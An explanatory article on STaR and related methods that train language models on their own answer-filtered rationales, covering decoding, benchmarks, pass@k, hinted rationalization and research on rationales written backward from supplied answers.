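# Bootstrapping reasoning from a model's own correct rationales

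## Rationales, fine-tuning and the benchmarks

Bootstrapping from a model's own rationales means training a language model on reasoning it wrote itself. The model attempts a large set of problems with known answers, writing out its working each time. The developers discard every attempt that ends in a wrong answer and train the model on the rest. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a repeated loop. The name is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", and several later methods borrow it.

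A *rationale* is the written intermediate reasoning that a model produces before its final answer. Many papers call it a chain of thought. The method's main appeal is that nobody has to write the rationales by hand. But it checks only the final answer, so it keeps rationales with invalid steps whenever the answer is correct. How much harm this does depends partly on how language models generate text and how researchers train and score them.

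### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program running the model picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It does not change a token once it has picked it. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) argued that this caused much of the trouble that models of the time had with mathematics, because the models could not correct an early mistake and the rest of the solution followed from it.

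There is more than one way to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a number called the temperature controls how random the draw is. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of picking token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

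If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why papers often write greedy decoding as "temperature 0".

### Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning

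A model trained only on general text can continue a document, but it may not do a given task in the form the user wants. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes the two usual remedies. One is few-shot prompting, in which the user puts solved examples in the prompt before the new question. Brown, Mann and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit. The model itself does not change, so a prompt without the examples gets none of the benefit.

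Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by continuing its training on examples of the task, usually thousands or more. For each token in a training example, it raises the probability that the model gives that token after the preceding ones. Formally, it minimises $-\sum_t \log p(y_{t+1} \mid y_1, \dots, y_t)$ over the tokens $y$ of the training text. When that text is a rationale, fine-tuning raises the probability of an invalid step just as it does that of a valid one, so any judgement of quality has to come earlier, when developers choose which rationales to train on.

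Fine-tuning needs far more data than few-shot prompting, but it had usually given better results. Brown and colleagues wrote that few-shot results before GPT-3 had been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models, although GPT-3 matched those models on some tasks.

### Why a written rationale can raise accuracy

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. With ordinary solved examples in the prompt, the model wrongly answered 27. When the examples included written reasoning, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Eight such examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems described below. (PaLM was Google's largest language model at the time,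 with 540 billion weights.) The effect also appears in fine-tuned models. A model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the GSM8K test problems when Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned it on full solutions, and 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to give the answer directly.

Why this happens is less settled. One explanation is about computation. A model does a roughly fixed amount of work per token, so an answer given at once gets only that much, whereas every written step adds more. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, favour this view and illustrate it with the expression

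$$\frac{(x+1)(x^2-1)}{x^3-x} - \frac{1}{x}$$

with $\pi$ put in for $x$. The expression simplifies to 1, whatever the value of $x$ (so long as it is not one that makes a denominator zero). Strong models of the period, GPT-4o and Claude, never got it right when they had to answer immediately. Asked to go step by step, a model can factor the numerator, cancel and subtract, and each of these is easy.

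Wei and colleagues tested a crude version of the computation hypothesis, and it failed. They had models write a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed for the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with no rationale. Putting the rationale after the answer did not help either, which counts against the idea that the worked examples only help the model recall relevant knowledge. Prompting for a bare equation helped little on GSM8K, though it did help on problems of one or two steps. A natural reading is that the extra tokens are useful because of what they contain. In the apple problem, for example, the "3" becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next step. This is compatible with the computation hypothesis only if the additional computation has intermediate results to work on.

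Rationales did not help every model or every task. Wei and colleagues found gains only in models of around 100 billion weights or more; smaller ones wrote fluent rationales that made no sense, and scored lower than when they answered directly. Even the largest PaLM model gained very little on commonsense questions like those in CommonsenseQA. A year earlier, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had found in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that writing out a solution first lowered accuracy on competition problems. How much a rationale helps depends on how well the model can write one, which is the ability the bootstrapping methods try to train.

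### The benchmarks

Most of the experiments use one or more of four public problem sets. A program can check the results in all four, so it can easily sort thousands of attempts into right and wrong.

CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built it by taking related concepts from a knowledge graph and paying online workers to write questions that only one of the concepts would answer. A typical question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the choices are mouth, grocery cart (the correct answer), super market, fruit basket and fruit market. The set has 12,247 questions, 9,741 of them for training. With five choices, guessing scores 20%, and Zelikman and colleagues note that simple word-similarity tricks reach about 30% without reasoning. Humans scored 88.9%, and the best model in 2018 scored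 55.9%. Some questions are ambiguous. In one, a man waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the options include both an airport and a train station. The official answer is the train station.

GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, contains grade-school math word problems, 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps to solve and comes with a human-written solution. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She bakes 8 dozen cookies, or 96, so each person eats 6. Because the answer is a number rather than a choice from a list, a lucky guess is much less likely than on CommonsenseQA. This matters a good deal for any method that uses a correct final answer as evidence of correct reasoning.

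MATH, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is a harder set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems are graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. Every solution puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares that answer with the reference answer, accepting equivalent ways of writing the same number.

MBPP ("Mostly Basic Programming Problems") tests code instead. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) collected 974 short Python tasks that an entry-level programmer should be able to solve, each with three automatic tests. They used 374 tasks for fine-tuning and 500 for testing. A program counts as correct if it passes all three tests. This still checks only the outcome, since a program may pass for the wrong reasons, but it is stricter than matching a letter from (a)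 to (e).

### Pass@1

Results on these sets often come as pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. It is one case of pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n$ samples for each problem, counting the number $c$ that are correct, and computing

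$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples in which none is correct. For $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$. If 50 of 200 samples are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95. When a model generates one answer per problem, for instance by greedy decoding, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

The two measures can differ widely. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues trained on code, solved 28.8% of their own test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100, so it could often produce a correct program even when its first attempt failed. Self-training tries to exploit this gap by finding the good attempts and making them more likely. The best temperature also depends on the measure. For one of Chen and colleagues' smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because many attempts are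 of little use if they are all alike.

The early scores on these benchmarks don't show what models can do now. In 2021, the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and they calculated that, on the existing trend, reaching 40% would take a model with about $10^{35}$ weights. By January 2025, Xiang and colleagues had reported that leading models, which were far smaller than that, had largely solved levels 1 to 3. Newer tests use much harder problems. On *MathNet* (2026), a collection of 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 78.4% and GPT-5 scored 69.3%, and newer models have since replaced both. A score like 10% on GSM8K is useful for comparing different ways of training the same small model.

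### The problem in 2022

At the start of 2022 there were two ways to get a model to write rationales, and neither was satisfactory. Developers could fine-tune it on human-written rationales, but these were expensive. For GSM8K, OpenAI hired contractors to write problems with full solutions, then had other workers solve every problem again to catch mistakes. Repeating this for each new kind of task was impractical. Programs could generate rationales from templates, but only for problems that somebody already knew a general method of solving. Wei and colleagues also thought that the cost of annotation could rule out fine-tuning on rationales, though they added that synthetic data might avoid that cost.

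The other way was few-shot prompting with a handful of rationales, which took little effort but left accuracy low. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion weights, did worse when prompted with rationales than when fine-tuned on the answers alone. It scored 36.6% with prompting and 60.0% with fine-tuning on the CommonsenseQA development set, and 3.1% and 5.8% on GSM8K.

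The largest PaLM model had overcome this gap on GSM8K, beating the best fine-tuned system when prompted with eight rationales. But it had 540 billion weights, so the gap was arguably mostly a problem for people with smaller models. They had plenty of questions with answers, but no rationales to go with them.

A precedent for solving this problem came from board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced a method called expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The method uses a fast neural network, the apprentice, to propose moves, and a slower search program, the expert, that plays out thousands of continuations before choosing one. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert finds a good move in each, and the apprentice trains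 to imitate those moves. The improved apprentice then guides the expert's search, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats. The method needs no human games. The resulting program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 search iterations per move. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used an independently developed version of the same idea.

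Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR. They kept its cycle of producing attempts, selecting among them and imitating the selected ones, but replaced the expert, which searches and improves, with a fixed check of the model's final answer against the known one.

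## How STaR trains on rationales that reach the right answer

STaR starts with a pretrained language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten example questions with written rationales. Zelikman and colleagues tested it with and without answer hints. Without hints, the loop goes like this:

1. Put the examples in front of a training question and have the model write a rationale and an answer. The model makes one attempt per question, by greedy decoding.
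2. Keep the attempt if its answer matches the known one, and discard it otherwise. This rule is the answer filter.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the attempts that passed.
4. Use the resulting model to attempt all the questions again, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

In symbols, let $M$ be the original model and $M_{n-1}$ the model from the previous round. For question $x_i$ with known answer $y_i$, $M_{n-1}$ writes a rationale $\hat r_i$ and an answer $\hat y_i$. Round $n$ is then

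$$\mathcal{D}_n = \{(x_i, \hat r_i, y_i) : \hat y_i = y_i\}, \qquad M_n = \text{train}(M, \mathcal{D}_n)$$

In each round, the latest model writes the rationales, but training restarts from the original model $M$. The model from round 10 is therefore $M$ fine-tuned once, and it benefits from earlier rounds only through better rationales. Zelikman and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting, where a model fits a small training set so closely that it does worse on new questions.

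Researchers disagree about whether to fine-tune from the original model or the latest one. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, reran STaR on newer small models and found that continuing from the latest model raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%. But most of the gain comes from one of their eleven comparisons, a causal-reasoning test on which accuracy rose from 53.4% to 94.2%. The other ten improved by about 1.9 points on average, and many of these runs used hints. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, still fine-tuned from the original model, again to avoid overfitting.

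STaR makes only one attempt per question. Several attempts at a higher temperature would solve more of the questions, but when Zelikman and colleagues tried this, with temperatures such as 0.5 and 0.7, they consistently got worse models. The extra correct answers too often came with wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the written working eventually became meaningless. Ten attempts also take about ten times as long as one. Most later methods sample several attempts, although Koh and colleagues did not find that more attempts reliably helped.

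### One round on CommonsenseQA

For CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues took their example questions from Wei and colleagues and edited the rationales slightly, correcting one wrong answer and stating the relevant knowledge more explicitly. In one example, the question is what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen, and the rationale is that blotters are designed to absorb liquids, so the answer is "blotter".

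With these examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 36.6% of the development questions correctly. If it did about as well on the 9,741 training questions, about 3,565 rationales passed the filter in the first round and about 6,180 did not. Some of those that passed reached the right answer by luck, since each question has only five choices.

Most of these rationales probably did not affect the model in that round. The first fine-tuning run had only 40 training steps (updates of the weights), each using 8 sequences of text, so it used 320 sequences in total. Koh and colleagues count each sequence as one example, which would mean that more than 3,000 correct rationales went unused. The run may have used more than 320 examples, because Zelikman and colleagues packed short examples into longer sequences. They increased the number of training steps by 20% each round because they had found that training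 slowly at first gave better models in the end.

The new model then attempts all 9,741 questions again, including those missed earlier. For example, GPT-J at first failed a question about where John would have to go to eat at an Indian restaurant on top of the Space Needle. After training, the model wrote that the Space Needle is a landmark in Seattle and correctly chose Seattle. By the end of the run without hints, the training data covered 69.7% of the questions, or about 6,790.

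### Results without hints

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA (development set) | GSM8K (test set) |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted with answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| None, prompted with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored close to chance when it answered directly from a few examples, so the ability that STaR built on showed only when the model wrote rationales. The model trained with STaR scored 8.8 points higher than the one fine-tuned on answers, even though the fine-tuned model had used every training question. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers. Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result, which probably makes the STaR figures slightly optimistic.

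The 68.8% came from fine-tuning on text that kept the example questions and rationales in front of each new question. When Zelikman and colleagues left the examples out of the fine-tuning text, the score was 60.9%, hardly better than the 60.0% from training on answers alone. They don't give a reason for the difference, but the model may learn more when the training text has the same form as the prompts it will see later. They did notice that keeping the examples in the prompt when the model writes new rationales stops its style from drifting away from that of the examples over the rounds. This also makes every prompt longer, which slows the loop down.

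The loop had far fewer correct rationales to start from on GSM8K, where 3.1% accuracy means that only about 230 of the 7,473 training problems would pass the filter in the first round. After 36 rounds, the model was training on 25.0% of the problems, or about 1,870, and solved 10.1% of the test problems. The gap between these two percentages was much larger than on CommonsenseQA, where they were 69.7% and 68.8%. The model had probably memorised some of the training problems. By the 30th round, when Zelikman and colleagues stopped increasing the number of training steps, a single run took 7,912 steps and used about 63,000 sequences from fewer than 1,900 problems.

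The model produced its own solutions, since the only human ones it had were the few in its prompt. It used the same number of calculations as the human solution in 53% to 57% of cases, and usually fewer in the rest. In one problem, a delivery man gives the first house half of each kind of bottle in his van, and the task is to find how many bottles he leaves there. The human solution takes seven calculations, handling the cider, the beer and the mixed bottles separately, whereas the model halved the total of 180. Most of the much shorter solutions, though, used mistaken reasoning and reached the right number by chance.

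The gain over training on answers alone also appears with a more recent model. Koh and colleagues ran STaR without hints on GSM8K using Qwen 2.5 3B, which has half as many weights as GPT-J. The model scored 76.0%, compared with 61.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt of the model fine-tuned on answers raised its score to 68.0%.

### Addition, one digit length at a time

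Zelikman and colleagues also trained GPT-J to add two whole numbers of one to five digits. The rationale is column addition written out line by line. To add 36 and 48, for example, the model adds 6 and 8, writes 4 and carries 1, then adds 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8. They generated 50,000 problems and drew 10,000 for each round. Before this training, even with worked examples in the prompt, the model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones.

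Without hints, the model generally did badly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. The filter is a likely reason. At first, nearly all the sums that pass have one digit, so the model trains on those. Once it can add single digits and carry reliably, it gets some two-digit sums right. These enter the training data, and the model can then begin to solve three-digit sums. Too much training at the start disrupted this progression. With 300 training steps in the first round, the model overfitted to one-digit addition.

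Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, built this progression into the training deliberately. They first trained a very small model on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first, which makes addition easier for a language model. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer than before and trained on its own answers together with the earlier data. It reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits, even though nobody checked the answers it trained on. This worked because the model was already accurate enough on sums one digit longer than those it had trained on. On multiplication and mazes, its errors built up from round to round until they added filters such as a majority vote among several models' answers.

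### The starting condition

The loop needs some correct rationales in the first round. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model than GPT-J, could not get started even on addition. They concluded that accuracy with the example prompts has to be above chance. On GSM8K, where blind guesses almost never succeed, 3.1% was enough. A multiple-choice test requires higher accuracy, because correct guesses also pass the filter and teach the model nothing useful.

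*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out this condition mathematically for a simplified version of the loop. In its smallest example, a problem takes two reasoning steps with two options at each, and a second wrong step cancels the first, so the final answer is right when both steps are right or both are wrong. If the model takes each step correctly with probability 0.6, both are right in 36% of attempts and both are wrong in 16%. The filter keeps these 52%, and both steps are right in 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the kept rationales. Training on them raises the accuracy of each step from 60% to 69%, and the next round starts from there. If the model instead picks each step at random, both steps are right in 25% of attempts and both are wrong in another 25%. Half of the kept rationales are then wrong, and training on them leaves the accuracy of each step at 50%.

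Chang and colleagues proved a general version for any number of steps and options. The loop improves the model if it is better than random guessing at every step or all but one, but not if it is at chance on two or more. The proof assumes that the model makes a very large number of attempts and exactly reproduces the mix of steps in its training data. Real runs allow fewer attempts, so a model can be slightly better than chance at every step of a long problem and still never solve it.

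They also tested the result on GPT-2, using tiny tasks such as converting a number to binary. They first retrained it from scratch on noisy solutions to set its starting accuracy at each step. When one step started at chance, GPT-2 reached nearly the best possible accuracy. When two did, it improved somewhat, which the theory does not predict, but remained well below the best possible accuracy. So GPT-2 can bootstrap if it starts with enough ability, and it probably failed on addition because it didn't.

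Newer models can fail in the same way. Koh and colleagues could not get any STaR-type method to improve Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, although the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 3B did well. Success depends on how hard the task is for the particular model. Developers often fine-tune a model on some existing solutions before they start the loop.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers has the same limitation. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network with ten branches to a given endpoint, a puzzle it never solved. They tried four training methods, three of them designed to cope with rare rewards, but none raised the success rate above zero. All four worked on a smaller puzzle that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

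Mixing in puzzles with five branches of five points each did work. The model learned these and eventually solved the large puzzle. Other easy puzzles did not help. With only two branches, the model learned to explore two and stop, which doesn't help when there are ten. The easier problems have to require the same skill as the hard ones. Developers still plan around this limit. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), the untrained model succeeded in about 2% of attempts on three groups of robot tasks and almost never on most tasks in a harder set. Training began with the three groups and added harder tasks once the model had started to succeed at them.

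### Why improvement stops

A loop that starts well still levels off, because questions the model gets wrong add nothing to its training. The model can learn to solve them only by training on other questions. Once that stops helping it solve new ones, the kept set changes little between rounds. Each round trains the same original model, so the result is then nearly the same too. In the runs without hints, this left about 2,950 CommonsenseQA questions and 5,600 GSM8K problems out of the training data.

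Even before that point, easy questions are overrepresented in the training data. Koh and colleagues found that over ten rounds on a set of school science questions, hard questions entered training once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. The imbalance also lasted across six datasets, where 91.2% of the questions in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later. More capable models and more attempts reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Zhong and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B attempt each of about 8,300 medical exam questions ten times, it got more than 500 of them wrong every time. They also found that self-training could eventually make a model worse.

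How soon the plateau comes depends on the set-up. *B-STaR* (2024) reports that earlier self-improvement methods levelled off after three to five rounds, and *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports two or three when the model receives no new information. STaR's 36 rounds on GSM8K are not really comparable, because its early rounds trained on so little data. *B-STaR* and *Mind the Gap* both suggest that the plateau may come from a loss of variety. After several rounds, the model's attempts at a question become very similar, so further attempts are less likely to find a correct answer it has not already found.

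One remedy is to keep adding problems. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) describes a related method that trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Its accuracy also levelled off. As the model improved, more problems became too easy for it to learn much from, and it still found no correct solutions to the hardest ones. Accuracy kept rising when each round used a new fifth of the problem set, since this added problems of middling difficulty. This approach requires many problems with answers. Zelikman and colleagues instead tried showing the model the correct answer to each question it had failed, so that it could write a rationale.

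## Writing a rationale backward from the supplied answer

Zelikman and colleagues gave the model hints on questions it had failed, which they called *rationalization*. For CommonsenseQA, the hint is the word "CORRECT" in brackets after the right choice. The worked examples at the start of the prompt include the same mark to show the model how to use it. In one example, about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the mark comes after "grocery cart". The rationale that follows is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense of the five choices.

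The model then writes a rationale and an answer for the question it failed. If it reaches the marked answer, the developers delete the mark and add the question, rationale and answer to the training data, as if the model had found the reasoning unaided. Otherwise, they discard the attempt. On GSM8K, Zelikman and colleagues put the final number in parentheses after the problem. For addition, they gave the sum first, and the model had to write out the column addition and then repeat the sum.

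In the notation used for the loop without hints, let $\hat r^{\text{rat}}_i$ and $\hat y^{\text{rat}}_i$ be the rationale and answer that the model writes after seeing the hint. Round $n$ then adds a second set of training examples:

$$\mathcal{D}^{\text{rat}}_n = \{(x_i, \hat r^{\text{rat}}_i, y_i) : \hat y_i \neq y_i \text{ and } \hat y^{\text{rat}}_i = y_i\}, \qquad M_n = \text{train}(M, \mathcal{D}_n \cup \mathcal{D}^{\text{rat}}_n)$$

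### Sampling with the answer in view

Without a hint, the model draws a rationale $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, the distribution of rationales given the question. With a hint, it draws from $p(r \mid x, y)$, the distribution given both the question and the answer. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, use Bayes' rule to show why the second can be a better place to look:

$$p(r \mid x, y) = p(r \mid x) \cdot \frac{p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

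The fraction compares how often this rationale leads to the right answer with how often the model gets the question right overall. Rationales that do better than average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

For example, suppose a model takes a sound approach to a hard problem in 2% of attempts and gets the right answer in 90% of those. Otherwise it takes its usual approach, which succeeds 1% of the time. Overall, about 2.8% of attempts are correct, so the model would need about 36 attempts on average to get one correct answer, but STaR allows only one attempt. Conditioning on the correct answer raises the probability of the sound approach from 2% to about 65%. If the problem were multiple-choice and the usual approach succeeded 20% of the time by luck, the probability would rise only to about 8%.

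Lin and colleagues also gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, the answers to 50 hard questions after it had failed in all eight attempts at each. For more than half of them, the model then wrote a rationale that a GPT-5 judge accepted as coherent and free of any sign that the writer knew the answer.

A model with a marked answer in its prompt doesn't apply Bayes' rule. It continues the text in whatever way its training has made likely, which may be to skip the search for an answer and write a justification. If it did follow the distribution that Bayes' rule describes, hints would just be a faster way to get the same rationales a developer would get by sampling without hints for long enough and keeping the correct attempts.

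### Results with hints

Hints helped most clearly on addition. After one round of training, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. The model also learned to add numbers of several lengths at once instead of one length after another, although not equally well. Zelikman and colleagues note that wrong working usually led to a wrong sum even with the hint, though less often than without it. The filter could therefore still remove most of the bad examples.

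They report an overall accuracy of 89.5% on addition after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without intermediate steps. They don't say which run the 89.5% comes from, but it is very likely the one with hints, because their graph of that run ends at round 16, while the run without hints continues well past round 20. In another run with hints, they introduced longer sums shortly before round 20. The model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained on, but its accuracy became less stable.

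| Task | Accuracy without hints | Accuracy with hints | Training questions solved unaided, in the run with hints | Further questions covered by hinted rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 72.5% | 78.2% | 8.5% |
| GSM8K | 10.1% | 10.7% | 28.2% | 0.5% |

On CommonsenseQA, hints raised GPT-J's accuracy almost to the 73.0% of fine-tuned GPT-3, a much larger model. The hinted rationales covered only about 830 questions, but the model also solved 78.2% of the training set unaided, compared with 69.7% in the run without hints. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that training on unhinted rationales changes the model little, at least in the first round, because greedy decoding produces rationales that are already the most likely under the model. Hinted rationales are less likely, so training on them changes the model more, which might explain why so few of them had such a large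 effect.

The gain from hints depended on the format of the training text. With the worked examples, hints added 3.7 percentage points, or about 45 of the 1,221 development questions. Without the examples, hints raised the score 9 points, from 60.9% to 69.9%.

The GSM8K gain is about 8 test problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. The run with hints also continued for at least ten rounds after the 36 without them, so the extra training may explain some of the gain. Hinted rationales covered very few training problems, about 37 according to the preprint and 1.2%, or about 90, according to the published version. One likely reason is that the model has to do several calculations to reach the number and can't work out which ones from the number alone, whereas on CommonsenseQA a single plausible sentence is enough to justify the answer.

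By the end of training, the model was getting about 2,120 questions wrong without a hint. Even with the answer marked as a hint, it reached that answer on only about 39% of these.

### Hint short-cutting

A correct final answer is weak evidence of good reasoning when the model has already seen the answer, since it can copy it. Zelikman and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen rationales that GPT-J had written with hints before any fine-tuning, all of which passed the filter. Three of them give no reason for the answer. Asked what would easily hide a snake, the model wrote that the answer must be something that would hide a snake, and that it is a thick forest. When the question is where an American town's courthouse is likely to be, the rationale discusses the capital city, which is one of the wrong choices, and then concludes that the answer is the center of town. Zelikman and colleagues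 thought the usual pattern of these rationales resembled template-matching more than reasoning, though they judged the quality to be about the same as that of rationales the model wrote without hints before fine-tuning.

When Zelikman and colleagues dropped the worked examples from the prompt after the first round, the model became worse at rationalizing as training continued. This is not surprising, because they deleted the hints before fine-tuning, so the model was training for longer and longer on text without hints.

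To prevent this, they left hints in some of the training examples. The model then seems to have learned that the marked answer is always right, and that it could give this answer regardless of its rationale. They call this *hint short-cutting*. Their example is the ambiguous question about the man whose wife is arriving from France. The model wrote that an airport is a place where people can wait for flights, and then gave the official answer, "train station". The rationale is a reasonable argument for the airport, but the filter would keep it, and training on it would teach the model that its conclusion need not follow from its reasoning.

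Newer models also write rationales backward from the answer. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion weights to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. When they gave it the label and asked for an explanation, it often wrote something like "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious". They wrote a more detailed prompt and had a second model discard any rationale that did not read like independent analysis. This removes the obvious cases, but a rationale written backward from the label can still read like independent analysis and pass the filter.

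Hints can also bring out biases. If the official answer to a question rests on a stereotype, an unaided model may never choose it, so the question stays out of the training data. Zelikman and colleagues warn that with the hint, the model may write a justification for the biased answer and then train on it.

### What a model learns from hinted rationales

Even a hinted rationale with no invalid steps may be a poor example to learn from. To solve a new problem, the model has to find an approach, and it may have to detect that the approach is failing and try another. A rationale written with the answer supplied can omit this search.

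Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, solve the same 935 mathematics problems in two ways, first with only the problem, and then with the answer as well and an instruction to write reasoning that arrived at it. They kept one correct solution of each kind for every problem and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set.

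The copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, about the same as before training. The copy trained on hinted solutions scored 78.9%. On problems from AIME, a much harder competition, the two copies scored 71.7% and 44.4%. The hinted solutions were shorter, but cutting the unaided ones to the same length made almost no difference. Both sets of solutions had passed the same filter, so if the hinted model had followed Bayes' rule, the sets would have been alike and the two copies should have scored about the same.

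Lee and colleagues found that the hinted and unaided solutions differed mainly in how early the answer appeared. It came in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the hinted solutions and 26.6% of the unaided ones. The copy trained on hinted solutions also gave early answers on new problems, where an early answer is often little more than a guess. It failed to reach any answer on 7.4% of the test problems, compared with 0.4% for the other copy. In a further test, Lee and colleagues took only the hinted solutions that gave the answer early and deleted the line where it first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text. This raised accuracy after training on them from 64.2% to 88.8%.

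In these tests, every solution in the hinted set came from a prompt that included the answer, whereas STaR uses hints only for questions the model has failed. The damage was smaller when Lee and colleagues also limited hints to failed questions. Adding the hinted solutions to the unaided ones lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2% to 91.2% and a second model's from 92.2% to 90.7%, even though the hinted solutions covered problems otherwise missing from the training data.

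This need not contradict the gain on CommonsenseQA, because GPT-J had much more to gain from extra examples than Qwen3-8B, which was already close to the maximum score. The second model in Lee and colleagues' experiments scored 79.6% before training, 82.4% after training only on hinted solutions and 89.7% after training only on unaided ones. So hinted rationales can improve a model but still be a worse choice than unaided ones. CommonsenseQA questions also tend to need one relevant fact rather than a long derivation, so a hinted rationale has less searching to leave out. Lee and colleagues found no clear harm on two multiple-choice tests, but they had trained the models on mathematics, so this doesn't show that training on hinted rationales for multiple-choice questions is harmless.

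Most of the harm came from the instruction to argue towards the answer. When Lee and colleagues left the answer in the prompt but told the model to derive the solution and reveal the answer only at the end, accuracy after training was 90.7%. With two more neutral instructions, it was 93.7% and 94.3%.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, had much less success with a similar instruction. They told a model to reason step by step and not reveal the answer until the end. Its reasoning then shared fewer words with the answer but depended on it more. They measured dependence by how much more certain the model became about each next token when it could see the answer. They attribute the increase to the model having to keep track of the answer in order to avoid mentioning it. Training on this reasoning also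 gave worse results than training on reasoning written without the instruction. They did better by having the model first outline abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then fill in the outline.

The disagreement may be due to the data. Lee and colleagues used mathematics problems, whose short answers are easy to hold back until the end. Peng and colleagues used general chatbot questions, where the answer was a whole written response.

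Several developers have stopped using hints, at least for mathematics. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) left hints out of a STaR-like method after early experiments with them produced many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. They instead sampled several attempts per problem without hints. Koh and colleagues turned hints off for their two mathematics datasets because hints clearly lowered accuracy, but kept them for the other tasks.

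Other methods use hints in a more limited way. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) starts with a hinted rationale for each question and replaces it once the model finds a correct one unaided. In the self-distillation methods of 2026, the model trains on its own unaided attempts, and a copy that has seen the solution only supplies word-by-word predictions for the model to match.

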